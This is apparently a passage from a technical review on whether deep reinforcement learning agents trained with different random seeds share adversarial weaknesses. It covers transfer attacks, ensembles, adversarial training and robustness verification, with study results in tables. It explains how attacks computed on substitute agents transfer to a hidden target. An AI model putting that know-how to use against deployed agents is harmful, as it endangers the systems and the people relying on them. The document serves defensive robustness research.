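Suppose instead that each weight is the sum of a part that the task teaches every seed and a private part that differs between seeds. Let ρ be the share of the variance in the weights that comes from the common part. If both parts are random, independent and roughly normal, an attack computed on one agent moves another agent's output ρ times as far as a direct attack would. An attacker who trains n copies and attacks their average does better, because the private parts partly cancel:

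relative strength = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Common share ρ | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 26% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

Real agents aren't linear, so the figures are only a guide, but they show why transfer can be partial, as Huang and colleagues found, and why a few retrained copies provide most of the available gain when the common share is large.

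### Onions on the counter

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup, as its cooperative task. The attacker chooses the starting state by making up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter.

Wang and Liu trained five independent agents with each of two methods and searched for the ten most harmful starting states for each agent. They then tested every agent on the 40 states found for the other four, running 100 games from each state. These states did less damage than the agent's own ten, but consistently more than random states.

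The agents appear to share some weaknesses that are more specific than a general vulnerability to unusual states. The search skipped changes that the agent often saw in normal play, so the transferred states might have been harmful only because they were unusual for every agent. But Wang and Liu also tested random changes with the same filter, and these did more harm than unfiltered random changes but less than the transferred states.

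The published scores are averages over all five agents, so they would look the same whether each agent's states moderately harmed the other four or two agents shared every weakness and the other three shared none. The difference matters to someone who has tested one agent and wants to know about another.

Weaknesses may also carry over less in easy tasks. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) took robot policies trained on demonstrations and tested whether attacks made for one algorithm worked on others. The transferred attacks were more effective than random noise in most cases, but they had little effect on the easiest task, lifting an object.

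### Swapping adversaries between seeds

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that in one case an adversary from another seed harmed an agent far more than the adversary it had trained with. They trained each simulated walking robot at the same time as an adversary that adds its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's strength. The adversary gains whatever reward the robot loses.

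Vinitsky and colleagues trained robots and their adversaries with several seeds, then paired each robot with the adversaries from the other runs for 20 trials per pairing. Each robot did well against its own adversary and very badly against the others.

They explain this with the example of a robot that learns to walk east in a crosswind. If its adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. An adversary from another seed may blow from the south, and then leaning north adds to the wind's push. Robots that each trained against three adversaries at once held up well when tested against adversaries from other seeds.

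The order is the reverse of that in Atari because these robots had trained against their own adversaries. A high score at the end of training therefore shows how well a robot handles the one opponent it trained against. Testing the robot against adversaries from other seeds takes little extra effort once those runs exist, and it reveals when the training score overstates the robot's robustness.

An agent and its retrained version show a similar asymmetry. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in their blocking game against the adversary that lay on the ground, which cut that adversary's win rate to around 10%. New adversaries trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining, and they also beat the original runner.

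### Can a secret seed protect an agent?

Keeping the training seed secret doesn't fully protect a deployed agent, because agents trained with different seeds share some weaknesses. An attacker who knows the training recipe but can't obtain the deployed agent's weights can train a substitute with another seed and search it for weaknesses that the target may share.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this defence on a classifier that identifies file types. Attacks computed on a model trained with another seed still worked, though less well than attacks computed on the target itself, and they worked better when the attacker retrained more models. This agrees with the linear calculation above, but the classifier learned from a fixed dataset. Agents that gather their own experience may differ more from seed to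 seed, which would make a secret seed somewhat more useful.

Work on robot control suggests that the remaining protection can be very small. *BadWAM* (2026) tested three variants of a model that predicts future camera images as well as actions. Transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than direct ones. In *ARB4WM* (2026), the choice of source agent mattered more. On a simple reaching task, attacks computed on one variant lowered the other agents' scores by about 76% of the maximum score, averaged over several budgets, compared with about 55% for attacks computed on another variant. An attacker can train several agents and keep the one whose attacks transfer best. Both studies compare variants of a design, so the figures for agents that differ only in seed could be higher or lower.

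Transferred attacks are sometimes stronger than direct ones. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. They resisted direct attacks because their gradients were a poor guide to harmful changes, but attacks computed on ordinarily trained classifiers cut their accuracy to below 10% in most cases. If one seed looks unusually robust, researchers should therefore also test it with attacks found on other seeds, since it may still have a weakness that direct attacks miss.

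Keeping the weights secret also doesn't protect against attackers who can interact with the agent. They can send it inputs and watch what it does, or train an opponent against it, as happened to the sumo wrestlers. A secret seed mainly protects against attackers who must prepare everything in advance and would find repeated training runs expensive.

### Combining several seeds

A defender who has trained several agents could use them together. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists agents from different random seeds as one way to form such an ensemble, with a majority vote or a weighted average to combine their decisions. (The term "ensemble defence" can also mean something else. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, average the output of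 three input filters and pass it to a single agent, so seeds play no part.)

In the linear model, averaging agents reduces the weaknesses private to each one but not those they share. A direct attack on the average of n agents has √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) of its effect on one agent, where ρ is the common share. With five agents, the attacker needs 2.2 times the budget for the same effect if the agents share nothing, 1.3 times if ρ is 0.5, and 1.04 times if ρ is 0.9.

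The way the agents take turns also matters. Suppose that an attacker shows the same false pattern at all 50 steps of an episode, that some of five agents always respond to it wrongly, and that one wrong action is fatal. The chance of success is then:

| Agents the pattern defeats | One agent drawn per episode | New agent drawn at every step | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.001% | 100% |
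| 3 of 5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Drawing a new agent at every step works poorly here because 50 draws will almost certainly include the weak agent. A vote works well until the attacker finds a pattern that defeats a majority of the agents. The taxi policies that Gross and colleagues combined by vote failed just as abruptly on longer shifts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested random switching on image classifiers, where each image needs only one answer, so the problem of repeated draws doesn't arise. Their network has two stages, each with 30 separately trained versions, and it randomly picks one version of each stage for every image. The strongest attack they tried, which had full access to the network, succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 100% against other defences based on randomness. It succeeded 81% of the time when each stage had only five versions. These attacks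 had to produce one particular wrong label, and producing just any wrong label would be easier.

An attacker who knows every policy in a set can search for weaknesses they share. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of games between teams of agents, victims that drew from a set of policies gained little protection once the attacker had access to the whole set. The study recommends refreshing the set and making its policies more diverse. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) proposes a similar defence for users of a wireless network. It selects saved policies whose channel-switching patterns differ as much as possible. The users switch between these policies more often than they could retrain their own, which is meant to make them harder for the attacker to imitate.

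Different seeds alone may not make agents diverse enough, but defenders can check this before relying on an ensemble. With five agents, they would compute attacks on each one and run them against all five, for 25 results, and also test each agent with random disturbances for comparison. If attacks computed on other agents do almost as much harm as attacks computed on the target itself, neither combining the agents nor hiding the seed will help much. If they do little more harm than random disturbances, having the agents vote is worth trying, and the next test should be an attack on all five at once.

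## Does robust training make every seed resistant?

Developers can also try to remove an agent's weaknesses during training. In the invented comparison, agents A, B and C succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time under attack. A training method that changed these rates to 95%, 65% and 35% would raise the average but leave the spread unchanged. One that changed them to 55%, 50% and 45% would narrow the spread without raising the average. Anyone who trains and deploys a single agent needs both a higher average and a narrower spread, but papers mostly report the average.

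### Training on attacked inputs

The most direct method lets the agent practise while an attacker falsifies its observations. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treats this as a contest in which the attacker looks for readings that minimise the return and training looks for weights that maximise the return under those readings. Each round has four steps:

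1. The program computes a false reading for the current policy, using seven steps of PGD.
2. The agent acts on the false reading, and the environment moves on from the true state.
3. A second network learns from these episodes to estimate the return the agent can expect under attack.
4. PPO makes actions that did better than the estimate more probable when the agent sees such readings.

In Ahmed's path-finding study, by contrast, the agents gather experience on true readings, and the program then falsifies about 30% of those readings before the agents learn from them. It computes the changes by attacking a frozen, ordinarily trained policy. When Ahmed attacked the current policy instead, the agents' choices became nearly deterministic within a few rounds, so they stopped exploring.

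Training on attacked inputs clearly raises agents' average score under attack. Wang trained five seeds per method on three Atari games. In Space Invaders, ordinary PPO agents averaged 2,836 points without an attacker and 63 under the strongest attack. Agents trained on attacked inputs averaged 2,719 without an attacker and 2,558 under the strongest attack.

### Penalising changes in action

The other main method is the SA penalty. It doesn't ask whether an action under attack earns a reward, only whether the agent acts the same way on true and false readings. In Ahmed's version the penalty is

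R = average over o of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o + δ) ) ]

Here o is a true observation and δ is a change within the budget. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of action probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an agent chooses "left" with 90% probability on the true reading. The divergence is 0.23 if the worst false reading lowers this probability to 60%, and 0.01 if that reading lowers it only to 85%.

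For each observation, training uses five PGD steps to search for the change to it that moves the agent's action probabilities most. It then minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus κR, where R is the penalty and κ is its weight. An agent that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero but is useless, so Ahmed gives the agents time to learn the task by keeping κ at zero for the first 5% of training and raising it to 0.8 over the next 15%.

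The box plots by Zhang and colleagues are still the best evidence on how this penalty affects many seeds. They show that the penalty raised the median and both quartiles of reward under attack.

### What happens to the two-sensor agents

In the earlier two-sensor example, ordinary training never changed the difference between each agent's two weights, which left some agents much more vulnerable than others. This suggests that robust training should narrow the spread when it reduces that difference.

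Training on attacked inputs does change that difference. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker shows the third agent, whose weights are (10, −8), the reading (0.8, 1.2) instead of (1, 1). Each rewarded update adds a multiple of this reading to the weights, so the second weight rises faster than the first and the difference shrinks. If training continues until w·x reaches 2s on attacked readings, the agents end up as follows:

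| Weights before | Smallest harmful change before | Smallest harmful change after |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| (10, −8) | 0.11 | 0.32 |

All three agents now resist attacks at the budget they trained on, 0.2. At 0.4, the third agent still fails and the other two don't, because training corrects little more once attacks at 0.2 stop causing mistakes.

A stronger training attack can widen the gap between agents. At a budget of 0.5, the attacked agents pick the right action 73%, 50% and 0.1% of the time when training begins. The third agent almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Training would improve the agents that were already fairly robust but do little for the weakest one. The penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reward. It acts most strongly on the third agent, whose probability of the right action falls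 from 88% on the true reading to 0.1% on the false one.

### Equal scores in Pong, opposite results under attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) lists the result of every training run in an appendix, so readers can compare agents with nearly equal clean scores. The Atari agents in the table below start from an ordinary deep Q-learning network, apparently the same one for all three runs of a method, and then train on attacked inputs.

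Here "one round" means 4.5 million frames at one budget. The simple curriculum raises the budget by 1/255 per round (pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255). The attacked reward is the lowest reward under PGD and three versions of FGSM with random starting points.

| Game and training | Clean reward, runs 1 to 3 | Test budget | Attacked reward, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, one round at 20/255 | 21.0, 20.8, 21.0 | 10/255 | 7.1, 18.3, −13.6 |
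| Pong, simple curriculum | 21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | 10/255 | −21.0, 20.4, 21.0 |
| Freeway, simple curriculum | 32.8, 32.7, 32.6 | 10/255 | 22.0, 26.2, 0.0 |
| RoadRunner, one round at 5/255 | 44,065, 39,890, 43,945 | 5/255 | 13,150, 20,160, 375 |

All three curriculum agents in Pong won every test game 21–0 without an attacker. Under attack, one lost every game 21–0 and another won every game 21–0, the widest possible gap. This is nearly the experiment that was missing from the evidence on ordinary agents, though it has only three runs per method.

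The curriculum comparison is flawed because Wu and Vorobeychik report the best agent found along each curriculum, and these agents may have trained for different numbers of rounds. But the one-round agents all trained for the same time, and they still differ by 32 points in Pong, out of a possible 42.

The runs presumably differ because of chance during this later training, such as in exploration, batch order and the random starting points of the training attacks. The paper describes the runs as independent but doesn't list their seeds. If they did share a starting network, differences in initial weights can't explain the gaps, and training every stage afresh could produce larger gaps.

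### Which RoadRunner agent is safest?

Runs 1 and 3 in RoadRunner had almost the same clean score, but under PGD one scored 35 times as high as the other. With 20 test episodes per agent, this difference is about six standard errors. Run 2's lead over run 1 is less certain, at 2.4 standard errors.

The order of those two runs also depends on the attack. Under FGSM with a single random start, run 1 scored 16,520 and run 2 scored 11,685 at a budget of 10/255. At 15/255, the scores were 4,140 and 1,725. PGD cut all three agents' scores to zero at both budgets, so there was no spread between them.

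Run 3's weakness would have been easy to miss, because under the same FGSM attack at 5/255 it scored 29,520, not far below the other runs' 33,110 and 33,670.

It is also missing from the main results, which show only the median run for each method. Wu and Vorobeychik rank the runs by their clean reward plus a third of each attacked reward. Run 2 resisted PGD best, but its lower clean reward makes it the median on this score, so it is the run shown for the method.

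Robust training gave more uniform results in FruitBot, a game where the player collects fruit. Nine PPO agents, three runs at each of three training budgets, scored between 17.7 and 26.0 on the training levels under PGD at 20/255, while an ordinary agent scored −0.7. Among the three agents trained at 10/255, the attack lowered each score by 7.0 to 7.4 points, so nearly all the variation in their reward under attack came from differences in skill.

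Wu and Vorobeychik found that adversarial training with PPO was generally "relatively stable". But they used PPO and deep Q-learning on different games, so their results can't show whether the algorithm or the game caused the difference.

### When robust training fails for some seeds

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the success of adversarial training was "highly dependent on the random seeds". In their experiments, the agent steers a small simulated robot towards a goal, and an attacker tries to steer it elsewhere by altering the agent's motor commands but not its observations.

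Lee and colleagues tried three ways of training against this attacker. Training a new agent and a new attacker together failed, and so did training a new agent against a finished attacker. Only training a finished agent further against a finished attacker helped. Lee and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too strong for some agents, which then got no useful signal from their bad episodes. The third two-sensor agent has the same problem at a budget of 0.5.

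Even the successful method may have widened the differences in vulnerability between agents. The attacker's average fell from 10.8 wrong destinations per episode to 6.0, while the ± figure rose from 3.0 to 4.9. This is roughly what would happen if half the agents ended up near 1 and the other half stayed near 11. But the figures appear to pool episodes and seeds, so greater variation within each agent could also explain them. The group contains only agents that were vulnerable to begin with, so the results don't show how the training affects naturally resistant ones.

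Lee and colleagues trained 20 agents with different seeds on a car-steering task, then trained one attacker against each. The attackers did worse against agents that usually gave commands at the limits of the permitted range. This could help developers spot resistant seeds, but with only one attacker per agent, some agents may have seemed resistant because their attacker trained badly. Constantly giving full-strength commands also wears out real machinery.

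Some seeds fail even without an attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that two of eight seeds typically failed this way in one task. A robust training method built on an unstable algorithm inherits such failures. With two failures in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3% to 65%, which is too wide to say how common they are.

### What an average can hide

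Of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed so far, Ahmed's appears to be the only one that prints attacked results for each seed of a robustly trained agent. His main method combines attacked inputs with the SA penalty. A final stage then adds random noise to the readings and trains the agents to keep the same preferred action. He repeated only this stage with three seeds:

| Fine-tuning seed | Mean success, 21 settings | Success in worst setting | Robots reaching their goals in worst setting |
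|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 94.6% | 72.5% | 87 of 120 |
| 7 | 95.1% | 75.8% | 91 of 120 |
| 123 | 94.6% | 84.2% | 101 of 120 |

Seeds 42 and 123 have the same mean, although their worst results differ by 11.7 points. The worst setting counts for 1/21 of the mean, so this gap changes it by only 0.6 points, and seed 42 makes up for it by doing slightly better in the other 20 settings. Also, 11 of the 21 settings use random noise or missing data rather than changes chosen by an attacker, so the mean mostly measures how the agents cope with mild disturbances.

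The differences between the worst results may still be due to chance. Each setting has 30 episodes with four robots. Sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points if the robots succeed or fail independently, and 7.6 if each team succeeds or fails together. The observed standard deviation is between the two, at 6.0. All three agents faced the same maps, which removes some of this noise.

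In the study, the first stage of robust training raised the mean result from 73.3% without protection to 92.4%, and the worst result from 2.5% to 59.2%. But each condition had only one agent, so the study can't show whether the training narrowed the spread between agents. The results also don't separate the effect of the attacked inputs from that of the penalty. The worst results may be too favourable, because PGD missed failures in the unprotected policy that the weaker FGSM attack found.

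An average over seeds can sometimes rule out a bad seed. In Boxing, where the highest possible score is 100, Wang's five agents averaged 97.6 under the strongest attack. If four had perfect scores, the fifth would have averaged 88, so no agent can have averaged less than that. Space Invaders has no such limit, so the average of 2,558 could include one poor agent.

Wang also reports that this method had the lowest training variance of those tested, based on learning curves from five seeds. But the curves were recorded under different conditions, because agents trained by Wang's method were attacked while they gathered experience and those trained by one rival method were not. The comparison after training pools 2,500 episodes from five agents, so its variance combines differences between agents with chance events within episodes. Greater stability is therefore plausible, but these results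 don't establish that vulnerability varies less between agents.

Wang ran PGD from 50 random starting points on each of 50,000 game states and compared the agent's action probabilities. Halfway through training, different starting points often led to very different behaviour, but by the end they rarely did. The attack's starting point thus matters less as training goes on, which could help the method narrow the spread between seeds. An agent that stops training early may keep more of the effects of the random starting points used in its training.

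### Training several runs and keeping the best

If some runs go wrong, a developer can train several and discard the bad ones. Wu and Vorobeychik do this in their full curriculum, which starts from a network that other researchers had trained to resist small changes. At each attack budget, they train up to three or five copies of the current best agent, depending on the game, and test them with and without attacks. The copy with the best combined score becomes the starting point for the next budget. One version of the method skips budgets that the agent already withstands.

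This works very well in Pong. Three agents from the full curriculum scored 21.0, 21.0 and 20.1 at a budget of 25/255, while an ordinary agent and the starting network both lost every game 21–0. Picking the best of three copies helps only if the copies differ, so the procedure benefits from the variation between runs.

Robust training gives less even results in some games. In BankHeist, three agents trained with the full curriculum scored between 1,286 and 1,331 without an attack, but 249, 720 and 251 under adversarial perturbations of size 15/255. Each agent took 60 training runs to produce.

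Another kind of population defence trains one agent against several attackers. Vinitsky and colleagues used three per robot. In their crosswind example, if each attacker were equally likely to blow from the north or the south, a quarter of the robots trained against three attackers would still face wind from only one direction, compared with 0.2% of those trained against ten. Attackers that train alongside the robot should cover both directions sooner, because pushing from the south works better against a robot that leans north.

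With either kind, the spread can be largest when the defence is only partly effective. For scores between 0% and 100% with a mean of μ, the standard deviation between agents can't exceed √(μ(100 − μ)). This limit is 50 points at a mean of 50% and about 22 at 95%. A defence that lifts some agents from complete failure therefore widens the spread at first, but the spread must narrow again as the average approaches 100%.

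### How many seeds would settle it?

Comparing two spreads takes more agents than comparing two averages. The table shows how many times larger one method's standard deviation must be than another's before a standard test finds a difference at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed scores:

| Seeds per method | Ratio of standard deviations needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 2.2 |
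| 15 | 1.7 |

Researchers would need nearly 20 seeds per method to have a good chance of detecting a method that halves the spread. Three to five seeds are enough to show that agents can differ, as in Pong, but rarely that one method makes them differ less.

Showing that practically every seed is resistant takes even more evidence. If three out of three agents withstand an attack, the recipe could still produce vulnerable agents up to 63% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. With five out of five, that limit falls to 45%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 agents with no failures. Each of Wu and Vorobeychik's Atari training rounds took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training 59 agents for one round each would take about 708 hours. A single Pong agent from their full curriculum took 66 rounds, or about 792 hours.

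## Does a certificate for one seed hold for another?

A robustness certificate for one agent does not extend to agents trained from other seeds, because it is calculated from that agent's weights and other seeds produce different weights. A claim about a training recipe covers every agent the recipe could produce, so it needs evidence from many of them. Certifying one agent therefore can't replace training and testing 59, even though training that many takes a lot of compute.

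On the true reading (1, 1), an attacker with budget ε can lower a two-sensor agent's w·x from 2 to 2 − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). With ε = 0.3, the result is 1.4 for the agent with weights (1.1, 0.9) and 0.8 for the agent with weights (3, −1). Both results are above zero, which proves that no permitted change can flip either agent's action. The result for the agent with weights (10, −8) is −3.4, so that agent has no such proof.

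### What a verifier calculates

One subtraction is no longer enough when the network has hidden layers. A verifier takes the network, a range of permitted inputs and a description of the unwanted output. It returns either a proof that no permitted input produces that output or an input that does. If it runs out of time, it returns nothing.

A tiny network shows how the search works. Its output is y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent acts correctly as long as y is above zero, and the attacker may choose any x from −0.8 to 0.8. The verifier first bounds each ReLU term separately. Each is at most 0.8, so y is at least 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which doesn't rule out a wrong action. The verifier then splits the range at zero. In each half, one term is zero and the other is at most 0.8, so y is at least 0.2 and the agent acts correctly for every x the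 attacker can choose.

Each additional neuron that needs such a split can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce a billion cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN reduces the work with tighter bounds, but no known method is fast for every network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that this is because the problem is NP-hard. The number of splits a proof needs depends on the weights, so two equally robust agents can get different results under the same time limit.

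Verifiers also have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on claims known to be false. A version of α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all of these claims for one small network, with each of five random seeds for the verifier.

### From one action to a whole episode

Marzari and colleagues classify α,β-CROWN as a step-wise verifier, which examines a single decision without considering the environment. If it proves that an attacker can't change the agent's action in any state the agent can reach without interference, then the agent's first action stays the same and leads to the same next state. The same holds at every later step, so the return under attack equals the clean return.

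Proofs at a sample of states guarantee much less. If the verifier finds a proof for 98% of states, and its successes are independent from step to step, it covers all 50 steps in only 36% of episodes. In the other episodes, the attacker may be able to change one action and divert the agent to unchecked states. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on lost return, but it doesn't help here because it depends on the largest change in behaviour over all states, including the untested ones.

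Proofs for agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles, often show only that the action can't change by more than a set amount. Small changes can add up, and Marzari and colleagues warn that an agent may fail over a long episode even if it is locally robust at every step.

A verifier would have to follow every sequence of actions the attacker could cause to bound the total reward directly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences. *CROP* (2021) offers certificates for single actions and for the total reward, and describes the total reward as harder to certify.

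Smoothing avoids the search by adding random noise to everything the agent observes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses it to certify the expected return when the attacker has one budget, τ, for the whole episode:

√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … ) ≤ τ

Here δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. Let p be the noisy agent's success rate without an attacker and σ the standard deviation of the noise. In the standard form of the result, its success rate under any such attack is at least

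Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ equal to σ, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time under noise is certain to succeed at least 74% of the time under attack, and one that succeeds 85% of the time at least 51%.

The formula doesn't include the weights, so two agents from different seeds get the same guarantee if they do equally well under noise. A developer can estimate p for a new agent by running episodes. But the budget is small. In the cart task, changing all four readings by ε at all 500 steps uses about 45ε of the budget, so with noise of 0.1 and τ = σ, the guarantee covers changes of only about 0.002 per reading. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy agent, which may perform worse than the original. Newer work such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still relies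 on smoothing.

Another approach is to verify the network together with a model of its surroundings. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* for a small racing car that steers by laser distance measurements. They tried to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. Their tool could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081. In real hallways with the reflective surfaces covered, the controllers drove safely in only about 90% of runs, because the sensor sometimes failed in ways that the model didn't include.

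### Ten networks, one recipe

Le and Cao provide the clearest measurement of how much certificates vary between seeds. They trained ten small image classifiers, all four-layer ResNets, on each of two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and pictures of the surface of Mars with or without frost. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their seed. They stopped training each network once its accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars.

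Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on each network, using the first 100 test images and several perturbation budgets. They also split the images in half and calculated how strongly the networks' results on one half correlated with their results on the other.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
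| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 45.5% |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 57.6% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

Accuracy, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. Someone who verified one MNIST network would have learned very little about how many proofs to expect for another.

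### How much of the spread comes from the seed?

The MNIST spreads are far above the 5 points that chance can produce with 100 test images. On Mars, chance could explain most of the spread at every budget except 0.0009. It could also explain the weak correlations, since each half has only 50 images. With ten networks, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation, 31.1%, runs from −40% to 79%. Le and Cao conclude that a network with many proofs on one set of Mars images can't be relied on to rank high on another. The warning is sensible, but a larger test might well find a more stable ranking.

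Stopping training at a fixed accuracy makes the networks almost equally accurate. This controls for clean performance, which most experiments on agents don't do. Le and Cao report that certified robustness varies 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy on MNIST, but part of that ratio comes from holding accuracy nearly constant. The networks may also differ in training time, because some seeds may have needed longer to reach the threshold.

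The published results don't separate images on which the verifier found a harmful change from those on which it ran out of time. Le and Cao set the time limit at five minutes because α,β-CROWN solved few problems after that point in a 2025 competition, but the competition used other networks. Attacking the images without a proof would narrow the uncertainty, because the true share of robust images lies between the share with a proof and the share that survives the attack.

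The choice of budget matters most, because the spread between seeds must peak somewhere between budgets that every network withstands and budgets that none does. On MNIST, the mean falls by 59 points as the budget rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. At that rate, seeds that differed by 0.001, or 14%, in the size of the change they withstand would produce a spread of roughly 29 points. The gap in certificates at ε = 0.007 is real, and the gap at a fixed budget is what counts for someone who must meet that budget, but the underlying difference between the networks is fairly modest.

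Le and Cao also compare their spreads with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper is between 2 and 10 points, less than the standard deviation on MNIST. Le and Cao suggest that such gains are unconvincing. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because their networks were not trained for robustness, and networks trained with the methods in those papers may vary less. On Mars, the spread exceeds the larger gains only at the budget of 0.0009.

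### 780 robots with proofs of their own

The MNIST and Mars networks are classifiers. For agents, the largest set of individual proofs is in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022). They trained small networks to steer a wheeled robot to a target using seven distance sensors, and kept 780 agents that had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. They had trained 260 of these with each of three algorithms: PPO, Reinforce (a simple policy-gradient method) and double deep Q-learning.

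For each agent, a verifier searched for sensor readings that would make the robot drive into an obstacle even though it could have turned away. The table gives the number of agents, out of 260, for which the verifier proved that no such readings exist.

| Algorithm | Obstacle slightly left | Obstacle straight ahead | Obstacle slightly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64 | 63 | 53 |
| Reinforce | 5 | 6 | 8 |
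| Double deep Q-learning | 1 | 12 | 2 |

The verifier returned a result in all of these cases, usually within seconds, so time-outs can't explain the differences. A developer who verified one of the 63 PPO agents that always avoid an obstacle straight ahead, and assumed that the other PPO agents did too, would have been wrong about 197 of them. When Amir and colleagues added three tests for driving in endless circles or turning back and forth, only two of the 780 agents passed all six.

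The 260 agents for each algorithm came from only 52 seeds, with five agents per seed trained for different lengths of time, so they aren't independent draws. The tests also cover broad ranges of sensor readings instead of small changes around the true reading, so they measure safety in unusual situations more than resistance to a limited attack.

In some of the groups of five, the verifier proved that an agent never circles endlessly but found that the same agent did after further training. This happened 21 times with double deep Q-learning, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A certificate can therefore become invalid when the developer continues training, even with the same seed.

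Attacks were an imperfect substitute for proofs. A gradient-based search for collisions found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier found.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 PPO agents on each of two navigation tasks, changing only the seed for the starting weights, and examined the five best. In the simpler task, these five succeeded in 91% to 97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 trials. The verifier still found inputs that would make each of them collide.

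A yes-or-no certificate would rate these five agents the same, but a finer measure separates them. Corsi and colleagues divided the possible inputs into regions where an agent is provably safe and regions where it may not be. In the regions that might be unsafe, they switched on a shield, a program that overrides dangerous actions. In the simpler task, the agents needed the shield between 29% and 45% of the time. In the other task, where a robot finds its way without a map, the five agents needed it 1.3%, 2.1%, 3.4%, 53.1% and 61.7% of the time. For this task, the safe regions were estimated by sampling rather than fully proven. Some of the variation may come from the way the method merges neighbouring regions, but that alone seems unlikely to produce such a large gap.

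### When a proof does carry over

A proof for one agent extends to another if their outputs are close enough. Suppose each agent acts correctly whenever its output is above zero, and a verifier has shown that agent 1's output is at least some positive number m for every permitted input. If agent 2's output always differs from agent 1's by less than m on those inputs, it also stays above zero.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the largest difference between two agents' outputs. A verifier takes both networks and checks whether any permitted input makes their outputs differ by at least a given amount. If one does, the next query uses a larger amount, and if not, a smaller one. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01.

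The calculation for the two-sensor agents needs no verifier. At ε = 0.3, the agent with weights (1.1, 0.9) has m = 1.4. Its output differs from that of the (3, −1) agent by at most 1.14, which is less than m, so the proof carries over to that agent. It doesn't carry over to the (10, −8) agent, because the difference there can reach 5.34.

This seldom saves work in practice. Every query involves both networks, so it will usually take longer than verifying agent 2 alone. Agents from different seeds can also behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In the same study, 16 agents for the cart task all earned high rewards in training, but 11 did poorly or only moderately well when the cart started on a much longer track. The method is better suited to nearly identical agents, such as an agent before and after a small update.

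### What several passing seeds establish

If no proof carries over, evidence about the recipe has to come from a sample of its agents. A simple formula gives the limits quoted earlier for five and 59 passing agents. Let q be the share of all agents from a recipe that would fail a given test. The chance that n independently trained agents all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

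q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

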